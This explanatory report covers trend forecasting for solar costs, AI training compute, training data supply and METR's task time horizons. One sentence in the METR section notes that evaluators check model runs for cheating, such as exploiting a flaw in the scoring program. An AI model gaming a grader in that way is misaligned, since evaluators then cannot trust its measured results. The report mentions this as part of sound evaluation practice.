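Solar module prices have since fallen faster than the median forecast. In 2024 Chinese modules sold on the spot market for around 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, while the median forecast for that year was 27 cents. The true gap is probably smaller, because spot prices in a glutted market run below the average selling prices in the older record. Even at face value, the spot price means costs fell by about 20 per cent a year for eleven years, twice the historical rate of about 10 per cent. The 2024 price is still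 only 1.7 standard errors from the median forecast, which is inside the 95 per cent band.

The band reflected the uncertainty in 2013 and gave planners a useful range of possible prices. But it still would not have alerted someone who was using it to detect a new growth rate.

### Breaks inside the error bars

Several of the cost series contain clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but their hindcasts included the periods when the breaks occurred, so the measured forecast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond therefore argue that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

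The best evidence that drifts don't change often comes from varying the number of past steps used to make each forecast. If drifts did change often, including older data would make the forecasts worse. Instead, when Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 steps to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would with a constant drift. The pattern also held at 35 steps, but only five technologies had enough data for that test.

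The result applies to a forecaster who keeps updating. With a window of five steps, each new step replaces an old one, so the estimated drift moves about a fifth of the way towards a new rate every year and reaches it after five. A line that was never updated would have done much worse, as it did with US output after 1973.

The pooled distribution also averages over thousands of starting dates, most of which had no break nearby. Its error bars are sensible for a forecaster who knows only the recent record. Farmer and Lafond did not separately score the rarer cases in which a forecaster has just seen six misses in the same direction. If breaks are rare but tend to follow such runs, the pooled distribution could be accurate overall and still give the wrong odds after a run.

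The pooled errors show one hint of changing slopes, which is that costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond caution that few technologies have enough data at that distance. Still, they had chosen technologies that improved over the full record, and that choice would probably make costs fall faster than forecast, if it had any effect.

### A century of information technology

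Over longer periods the constant slope looks less secure. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of performance: how much information a device can store, transmit or process, each with a counterpart that takes cost into account. Five of the six records go back to the nineteenth century. To describe them, Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve that includes steady exponential growth as a special case:

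log y(t) = (1/λ)·log(1 + λ·(a + b·t)) + noise

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the familiar straight line. If λ is negative, the line bends upwards and the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.69 times the size of λ. With λ at −0.1, for example, the doubling time gets about 0.07 years shorter every year. All six estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant.

A doubling time that shrinks at a constant pace reaches zero on a definite date, when performance would be infinite. That can't happen, so if this curve is right, a regime change must come before then. Nagy and colleagues also tried two straight segments joined at a break, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The two segments had a better BIC than the original curve for five of the six measures, and the double exponential had a worse one for four, but the differences were too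 small to choose between the three curves. All three lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely after it.

Nagy and colleagues do not treat the fitted break dates as technological revolutions, and they expect the two-segment model to forecast badly. They ask what would rule out a third trend once a forecaster allows two.

Their rejection of the straight line is less secure than the six significant results suggest. They allowed neighbouring errors to be correlated, but only with a correlation that fades over time, and they never compared the curves with a random walk with constant drift, which can also bend by chance. Such a walk is as likely to bend down as up, though, and all six measures bent up. It is hard to say how much weight that deserves, because the same devices appear in more than one measure. The data also consist only of records, which are sparse in the early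 decades.

Even so, the two findings are compatible. Farmer worked on both, and Farmer and Lafond note that steady exponential improvement may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose a technology improves by 0.30 log units a year with a K of 0.25, and the yearly rate rises by 0.005 each year. After 10 years the acceleration has added 0.28, too little to detect when independent shocks have a standard deviation of 0.79. After 50 years it has added 6.4, and the standard deviation is only 1.8. The rate has nearly doubled to 0.55, although no single decade would have given a forecaster good reason to stop assuming a constant drift.

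### The method since

Forecasting costs from cumulative production instead of time probably wouldn't remove the long runs of misses. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up led by Lafond, compared this law's forecast errors with those of the time-based law and found Wright's only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size.

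*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of these time-series models from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. It also covers patent networks and the curves that describe how technologies spread. The review presents the method as research in progress and ends with unfinished work and a research agenda.

A technology's use cannot grow exponentially for ever, so forecasting diffusion requires a different trend. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight line with an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 290. The interval spans a factor of sixteen, largely because it is uncertain when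 growth will slow and where it will stop. INET Oxford now plans to track the spread and performance of AI alongside the energy transition.

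## Training compute: growth rates revised era by era

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grows much faster than the cost of milk or solar modules falls, so an error in its growth rate leads to a larger forecast error. Estimates of training compute go back to 1952. Researchers have revised the growth rate several times since 2018, partly because growth changed and partly because they changed which models they counted.

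### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives the fastest of the published rates. OpenAI estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games in 2017 by playing against themselves. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

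Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold in about five years, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI warned that it could not tell from past trends how long this growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term.

Training compute stopped growing at the old rate almost at once. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) recounts the researcher Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came 31 months earlier. At the old rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

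### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ operations to train, so by Lyzhov's ratio, AlphaGo Zero took about 2×10²³. (OpenAI's own figures put it nearer 1.5×10²³, but the difference has little effect on what follows.) The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶.

From October 2017 to July 2025 is 93 months. The old trend gives

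93 / 3.4 = 27.4 doublings, or growth of 1.7×10⁸

and so a forecast of 3.4×10³¹ operations. Grok 4 fell short of that by a factor of about 70,000, or 4.8 units on a base-10 log scale. Compute actually grew 2,500-fold, which is 11.3 doublings, so the doubling time that held was

93 / 11.3 = 8.2 months

Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would put the doubling time at 6.4 or 11.7 months, still well above the old trend's 3.4 months. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost $490 million. At the same price per operation, the run implied by the old trend would have cost about $34 trillion, compared with the $1 trillion a year that OpenAI estimated in 2018 for the whole world's hardware budget.

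A small sample does not fully explain why the 3.4-month doubling time produced forecasts that were too high. Sevilla and colleagues later fitted a line to 31 models from the same five years and got 3.7 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 6.2. Even a doubling time of 6.2 months gives a forecast for July 2025 that is 13 times too high.

The 8.2-month doubling time averages two very different periods. Record training compute rose by half in the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, then about 1,700-fold in the 61 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling every 5.7 months. AlphaGo Zero was an odd starting point. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for its training and $4.6 million for GPT-3's, so GPT-3 used more compute for about an eighth of the money.

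This is close to how a fixed line plus noise behaves. AlphaGo Zero landed far above the line, and the record then barely moved until the line caught up. A random-walk forecaster would have treated the jump as permanent. Even with growth of 4.2-fold a year, roughly the field's actual rate since 2018, a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero is 27 times too high for July 2025.

### Three eras, and how they got their dates

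Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for models of ordinary size. They also identified a second group, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for these large-scale models doubled every 9.9 months.

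The first break is easy to see but hard to date, because the slope changes without a jump. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 largely based on the history of the field. By then researchers were already training models on graphics chips, and a few deep networks had competitive results. Many people instead start the era with AlexNet in 2012. The choice barely affects the doubling time afterwards, which is 5.6 months with one date and 5.7 with the other.

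The second break is less well supported. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which models were unusually large, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their decision, 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same time. The threshold therefore can't confirm that the decision was right. Trying lower thresholds changed the doubling time of the large group only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but every version assumes there are two groups.

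Without that assumption, the same data show a single trend that slowed, with compute doubling every 3.7 months until December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterward. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends, partly because a drastic change in funding would explain the large models, though they say they are not confident in the distinction.

Their data also show that a close fit does not guarantee a trend will continue. Among the seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.0 months, and this trend explains 95 per cent of the variation. For the large models that followed, the doubling time was 8.7 months.

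### Which models count

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for notable models since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. A model could qualify as notable through citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. Epoch AI separately analyzed frontier models, defined as those in the top ten for training compute when they came out. For each set, it used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare a single line with two joined lines.

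| Models | Change in BIC from adding a bend | Date of the bend | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable, from 2010 | +6.2 | – | 4.1× |
| Top ten at release, from 2010 | −37.9 | January 2018 | 3.3× after the bend |
| The same, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | −20.9 | January 2018 | 4.2× after the bend |
| All notable language models, from June 2017 | +10.5 | – | 9.5× |
| Top ten language models, from June 2017 | −14.9 | June 2020 | 5.0× after the bend |

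Lower BIC is better, so a trend with a bend scores worse than one without for all notable models but much better for the top ten, over the same years and from the same database. The two AlphaGo systems account for nearly half of the bend's advantage in the top ten. In the earlier records of Sevilla and colleagues, growth in record-setting models also slows noticeably after 2015 if these two systems are included. Without them, the doubling time is 7.2 months before 2015 and 7.5 months after.

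Language models started far below the largest game-playing systems in training compute and grew 9.5-fold a year as they caught up, so their growth rate was a poor measure of how fast the frontier was moving. Once the largest language models reached the frontier, around the time of GPT-3, their growth slowed to about the frontier's pace. Anyone who had extended the faster rate beyond 2020 would have mistaken temporary catch-up growth for a lasting trend.

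The estimated growth rate depends on how a frontier model is defined. Epoch AI's old definition, which used the 0.76 threshold, would have given growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, while the top-ten rule gives 5.3-fold. For notable models, Epoch AI has raised the citation requirement from 1,000 to 5,000 and now also admits models for a high training cost, so spending affects which models enter a series that forecasters use to measure the effects of spending.

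A BIC difference of 37.9 corresponds to odds of more than a hundred million to one in favour of a bend. Those odds deserve little trust, because the calculation assumes independent errors and Epoch AI did not include a random walk among the models it compared. Epoch AI calls the bend's date and the growth rates fragile. It summarises recent growth as 4- to 5-fold a year.

Later data fit that summary. Gemini Ultra, a Google model of December 2023, took about 5×10²⁵ operations to train. Growth of 4 to 5-fold a year from there implies between 4.5×10²⁶ and 6.5×10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶. Forecasting was much harder when GPT-3 was released. In the data up to then, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models, and extrapolating those two rates to July 2025 gives forecasts that differ almost fifty-fold.

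### Fixed lines and their error bands

Epoch AI gets its growth rates by fitting fixed lines to the data. To get an interval, it repeatedly draws random sets of models from the data, refits the line to each set and measures how much the slope varies. This treats each model's distance from the line as independent of its neighbours'. When Epoch AI checked its 2024 rates against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, it started from an actual model, GPT-3, as a random-walk forecaster would, but it gave no uncertainty band for shocks along the way. Its projection of model counts up to 2030 uses conservative and aggressive scenarios, in which investment and the number of models grow at different rates. These scenarios allow for a change of slope but do not model accumulating shocks.

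Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6-fold. Over four years, the central forecast is 625-fold growth, and the interval runs from 256-fold to about 1,300-fold, a little over a factor of two either way. This range is a baseline for seeing how much persistent shocks would widen the band.

The forecast-error formula for a random walk depends on the size of the yearly noise, which can be roughly estimated from five large training runs: AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3, GPT-4 (2×10²⁵ operations, March 2023), Gemini Ultra and Grok 4. The growth between them implies noise of about 0.43 log units a year, which makes the 90 per cent band four years ahead a factor of about 55 either way. Without AlphaGo Zero, the noise falls to 0.06 and the factor to 1.8.

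The second figure is surely too low, since the compute estimates can be off by a factor of three or more. But five data points are too few to show where the true value lies between 1.8 and 55, which depends mostly on whether budgets allow another AlphaGo Zero.

### What moves the slope

A training run's compute is the number of chips times their effective speed times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. The product of these rates is about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on some factors.

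Growth in training compute can also be estimated by multiplying growth in spending by growth in chip performance per dollar. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from developers spending more each year.

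*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) argued that experiments growing at the rate OpenAI had reported would soon become unaffordable, although the data still fit that trend well. OpenAI had also named cost as an eventual limit, but it expected room for several more years of growth.

The length of training runs may be the next limit on growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs would reach nine months around 2027 (90 per cent interval 2025 to 2029). If they then stop lengthening and nothing else changes, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

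That would be a regime change, and it would take years to detect from the data points alone. The slope would drop by 0.15 log units a year. If the yearly noise is 0.2, between the two estimates above, a random-walk forecaster who knew the old rate exactly would need seven or eight years of data for the shortfall to reach two standard errors. Someone who knew how long training runs were lasting could predict the change before the first low point appeared.

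How a forecaster should respond to a surprise also depends on its cause. If the cause is a single unusually expensive project, its effect on the forecast should fade. If budgets become permanently larger but grow no faster than before, the result is a level shift, in which the trend moves up but keeps its old growth rate. If budgets grow faster every year, the growth rate itself changes, which is a regime change.

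Drivers can also be a misleading guide to growth in training compute, because developers can replace one with another. A company that can't usefully train for longer can train on more chips. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year from 2024, but that need not slow the largest training runs immediately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the top laboratories could still increase their compute faster than the supply grows by taking a larger share of it, though not indefinitely.

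### The missing record after Grok 4

In September 2026, 14 months after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run. Had the record grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached about 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times Grok 4's compute. From GPT-3 to that September, the record grew only 3.3-fold a year, compared with 4.3-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4's release. Epoch AI's headline rate stayed at fivefold, as expected for a line fitted to six years of models.

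Growth in the training compute of the best models, as opposed to the largest, had slowed earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training methods. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for post-training afterward. From about September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could therefore outperform GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, and under pressure from competitors it released GPT-5 before learning to apply the new methods at full scale.

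Epoch AI expected this saving to run out. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could then keep scaling only by enlarging the whole run. They kept buying chips, so they would have the capacity to catch up. If that account is right, the shortfall is temporary and training compute should move back towards its earlier trend.

The drivers of training compute have kept growing since. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, which may partly explain the recent pace of Anthropic's models. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs are also getting 1.4-fold longer each year, so the compute used in the largest run could grow about 4.6-fold a year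 if a developer devoted the largest data centre to a single run.

Much of the new capacity goes to serving users and to experiments, which Epoch AI finds take many times as much compute as final training runs. Developers also rarely publish their figures, so a larger run may well have happened without being recorded. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible causes of the slowdown they saw in 2022. The spending and the data centres make a lasting slowdown less likely than the 14 blank months suggest, but developers may have found better uses for their chips than ever larger training runs.

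## Training data: a trend approaching a ceiling

Language models need text as well as computation, and the supply of text grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, estimated that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year and the amount used to train AI by 200 per cent, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. At those rates training sets must eventually use up the supply, so forecasters have good reason to expect this exponential trend to slow.

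### Two projections of demand

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways and compared each projection with the stock of text. One projection extends the past growth of language datasets, which had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. The largest held about 2 trillion words.

The other projection starts from training compute. Training takes about six operations for each combination of a parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and a token (a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word). With N parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore

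C = 6·N·D

For a fixed C, a standard model performs best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 0.3·D², so D = √(C/0.3)

The amount of training data needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow 2.2-fold a year. A training run as large as Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion tokens.

Both projections showed the supply of high-quality text, such as books, papers and filtered web pages, running out in 2024. For all text, including low-quality text, the projected dates were 2032 and 2040.

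In a revision under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date for usable text back by four years.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of datasets | 1.7-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Usable stock | 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17) | 300 trillion tokens (100 to 1,000) |
| Central date for full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2032 |

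Demand was growing faster than the first version had assumed, which alone would have brought the date forward. But the estimated stock grew much more. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the 2022 stock of about 10 trillion tokens by five. They had also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. The 300 trillion is therefore an *effective* stock that counts repeats. The raw stocks in the revision are about 130 trillion tokens for the public archive Common Crawl, 510 trillion for the indexed web, and 3,100 trillion when private messages and closed platforms are included.

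The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train smaller models on more text than is optimal for their training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Using f times the optimal number of tokens per parameter multiplies the data needed by √f. An f of 5 adds one year's growth in data use, which moves the revised date from 2028 to 2027. An f of 100 increases the data needed tenfold, equal to nearly three years' growth, and moves the date to 2025. Meta's Llama 3-70B had an f of about 10.

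Running out of text would not immediately stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model, gaining the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before performance levelled off.

### The misses a ceiling produces

A simple model of a trend that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, an S-curve that flattens as it nears a ceiling K. If E(t) is the value on the old exponential trend, the curve is

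y(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K)

and on a base-10 log scale its gap from the trend line is

residual = −log10(1 + E(t)/K)

This is always negative. While E is small compared with K, it is close to −0.43·E/K, so the gap widens at the same exponential rate as the trend itself. Suppose the trend starts at 3 trillion tokens and grows 2.4-fold a year:

| Year | Trend (trillions) | Actual, ceiling 300 | Residual | Actual, ceiling 1,000 | Residual |
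|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.00 | 3 | −0.00 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | −0.01 | 7 | −0.00 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | −0.02 | 17 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 41 | 36 | −0.06 | 40 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | −0.12 | 91 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 239 | 133 | −0.25 | 193 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 573 | 197 | −0.46 | 364 | −0.20 |

The two ceilings differ by 700 trillion tokens, but the values observed in year 3 differ by only 4 trillion. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the year 3 residual under the lower ceiling will usually fall between −0.16 and +0.04. A residual of −0.16 implies a ceiling of 96 trillion tokens, and +0.04 implies no ceiling.

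Even a forecaster who knows the old trend line exactly, and can assume independent errors, has to wait until year 5 for the misses to add up to two standard errors. By then the series has reached 44 per cent of its ceiling. If the noise accumulates as in a random walk, the forecaster has to wait until year 6, when the series has reached 66 per cent of its ceiling.

In practice, forecasters refit the line as data arrive, which hides the bend further. A line fitted to years 0 to 4 of the lower curve, without any noise, rises 2.25-fold a year. Its residuals are no larger than about 0.02, and they no longer share a sign, because the middle years lie above the line and the two ends lie below it. The fit looks excellent, but it predicts 398 trillion tokens for year 6, which is twice the true value and well above the ceiling. The run of small negative misses that warns of the bend appears only when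 the data are compared with a line fixed before the bend began.

The trend may end without a run of small deviations beforehand. Villalobos and colleagues model dataset size as staying on trend until it reaches the stock of available data, then slowing to the stock's own growth rate.

If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of data shifts the date of exhaustion by only 2.6 years. The growth rate affects that date as much. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, growth of 1.7-fold a year reaches 300 trillion at the end of 2029, while growth at Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.7-fold would have reached it in August 2026.

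### Through the first ceiling

Datasets soon exceeded the limit in the 2022 version. Epoch AI's table of language models lists 36 trillion training tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. That is about 29 trillion words, above the upper estimate of 17 trillion for high-quality text.

The early misses were also above the trend, whereas a series nearing a ceiling should fall below it. Extending the 2022 trend from 2 trillion words in October 2022 gives about 9 trillion tokens for April 2025, and Qwen3 used four times as many. Part of the excess came from a change in how developers trained models. DeepMind trained Gopher, in December 2021, on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla, four months later, on 1.4 trillion with slightly less compute. Developers had learned that their models were too large for the amount of training text. Later they used even more text than was optimal for their training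 compute, to make models cheaper to run. Each of these changes can raise the series by only a limited amount, but when companies adopt them over several years, the trend looks steeper.

The published record has barely risen since April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, about twice the 15 trillion of DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 but slightly fewer than Qwen3. Other 2026 models used fewer tokens: 12.5 trillion for *Motif 3* (2026), 10.6 trillion for the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and 8.2 trillion for the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

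Training data grew exactly 2.4-fold in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives 100 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek used, for a residual of −0.48. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 300 trillion would have produced a residual of only −0.12. A residual of −0.48 requires a ceiling of about 50 trillion, but the record in April 2025 would then have been 21 trillion, and Qwen3 was on the trend line at 36 trillion. The series went from on trend to flat without the gradual slowdown of a logistic curve.

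A hard limit could do that. The 300 trillion tokens include repeats. Dividing by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and no single company can obtain all of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in scaling up pre-training to companies running short of chips and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Dataset sizes alone can't show whether the cause is a data limit or these other factors, because either would leave the record flat.

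Epoch AI's table is also badly incomplete. It runs to August 2025 and has no entry for Grok 4, the largest known training run. One of its last entries, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is listed at 150 trillion tokens, while a smaller version released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. If the larger figure is right and comparable with the others, the record in August 2025 was 0.5 log units above the line. Whether the latest miss is above or below the line therefore depends on a single uncertain entry.

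The compute-based projection has held up better, partly because it allows for delay. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of 5×10²⁸ operations, a hundred times Grok 4's, to use the full stock. Such a run would come in mid-2028 if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, or in mid-2029 if growth resumed only in September 2026.

### What a token count now counts

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, defines the series as the number of *unique* data points used in training. Its notes give the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. Counting the same text in tokens instead of words raises the figure by 0.10 log units.

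Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several common words into one token, so the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers that *Motif 3* compares it with. That adds another 0.08 orders of magnitude. These differences are as large as the small misses that forecasters hope will reveal a change of trend.

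Repetition makes a bigger difference. A model that makes four passes through 30 trillion unique tokens processes 120 trillion. The gap between the two counts, 0.60 orders of magnitude, is more than a year's growth at Epoch AI's rate. Continued training raises a similar problem. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Kimi-K2.5* (2026) describes a successor built by training the finished K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. The successor's entry in the series could reasonably be 15 trillion or 30 trillion.

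In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested how much further text written by other models can stretch a limited supply of human text. They trained models of 0.4, 1.1 and 2 billion parameters with a tenth of the optimal amount of human text. Repeating the same text typically stops helping much after about four passes. Their method instead has a generator rephrase each document or recast it, for example as questions and answers. They reward the generator for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the model being trained has yet to learn.

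Yu and Xiong measure the benefit in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same performance in a single pass. Their method yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. At the two larger sizes, it even beat training on the same quantity of fresh text. If the gain over repetition carried over to the largest models, it would extend the supply by two years or less at 2.4-fold annual growth. It may not, because the test models were hundreds of times smaller.

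Developers already mix human-written and synthetic text. The corpus for A.X K2 combines web pages and books with synthetic reasoning problems and records of simulated agents at work, and its later stages add instruction-style examples that once belonged to post-training. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data to avoid degrading the model, then adds its own agentic data during training. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a single-stage recipe that uses only synthetic data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its graded attempts, generates much of its training material as it goes, so pre-training totals such as Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens don't include that material.

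### A new regime or a new series

A forecaster can call a break in a trend a regime change only if they measured the same quantity before and after it. In a hypothetical example, a company trains on 30 trillion tokens of human text one year, and on the same 30 trillion plus 42 trillion synthetic tokens the next. The synthetic tokens keep the total exactly on trend, at 2.4 times the previous year's, so the total shows no break even though the use of human text has stopped growing.

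When statisticians change the definition of a series, they usually calculate both versions for an overlapping period and join them there. For training data, that would mean counting human, synthetic and repeated tokens separately for the same models and checking whether the slope of each count had changed. On present evidence, the use of unique human text has probably slowed among companies that publish their figures. The total token count is better treated as a new series, because it includes synthetic and repeated tokens, which are supplied differently from unique human text.

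The stock of human text grows by a few per cent a year whatever AI companies do, but they can make more synthetic text by running more chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that generating data takes around 20 per cent of developers' compute. To the extent that developers train on synthetic text, the token count has become a second measure of compute, and the 300 trillion tokens of human text no longer limit it.

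Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* addresses the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take decades to collect. It argues that AI systems could first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If they did, a training set below the old trend line would be a sign of faster progress, the opposite of what it meant in 2022.

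## METR's time horizon: from doubling every seven months to every four

METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, whereas training compute and token counts measure what goes into it. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Most of the models released between the two estimates were above the seven-month trend, much like the six fast releases in the opening example. But each model's time horizon is a statistical estimate from a set of tasks, so changing the tasks can also change the trend.

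### From task results to hours

METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years' experience but don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable measurement of human completion time for 29 per cent of the tasks and relies on estimates instead.

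METR then runs the model six times on each task and looks for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. A logistic curve relates the results to task length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50 per cent chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is

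t = 2^(α/β)

Suppose β is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour. The model then has a 35 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 23 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the horizons on a log scale against time and fits a line.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern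 across 26 models. In their analysis, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. Extra runs of the same task therefore add little information, and the estimate depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

### Twenty months at two speeds

Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted the data through March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. They also found a steeper trend among models released since 2024, but there were too few of these models to be strong evidence of a lasting change. METR described growth over the rest of 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

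By November 2026 the difference was hard to miss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the 3.6-month doubling time and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Over the twenty months between, the two speeds give

20/7 = 2.9 doublings, or about 7 hours

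20/4 = 5 doublings, or 32 hours

An increase from one hour to 27 is 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slower than 3.6 months, which would have produced a horizon of 47 hours. The starting point explains much of the difference. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and growth from there to 27 hours works out at one doubling every 3.6 months. (Both calculations join measurements from different sets of tasks, so they are only rough checks.)

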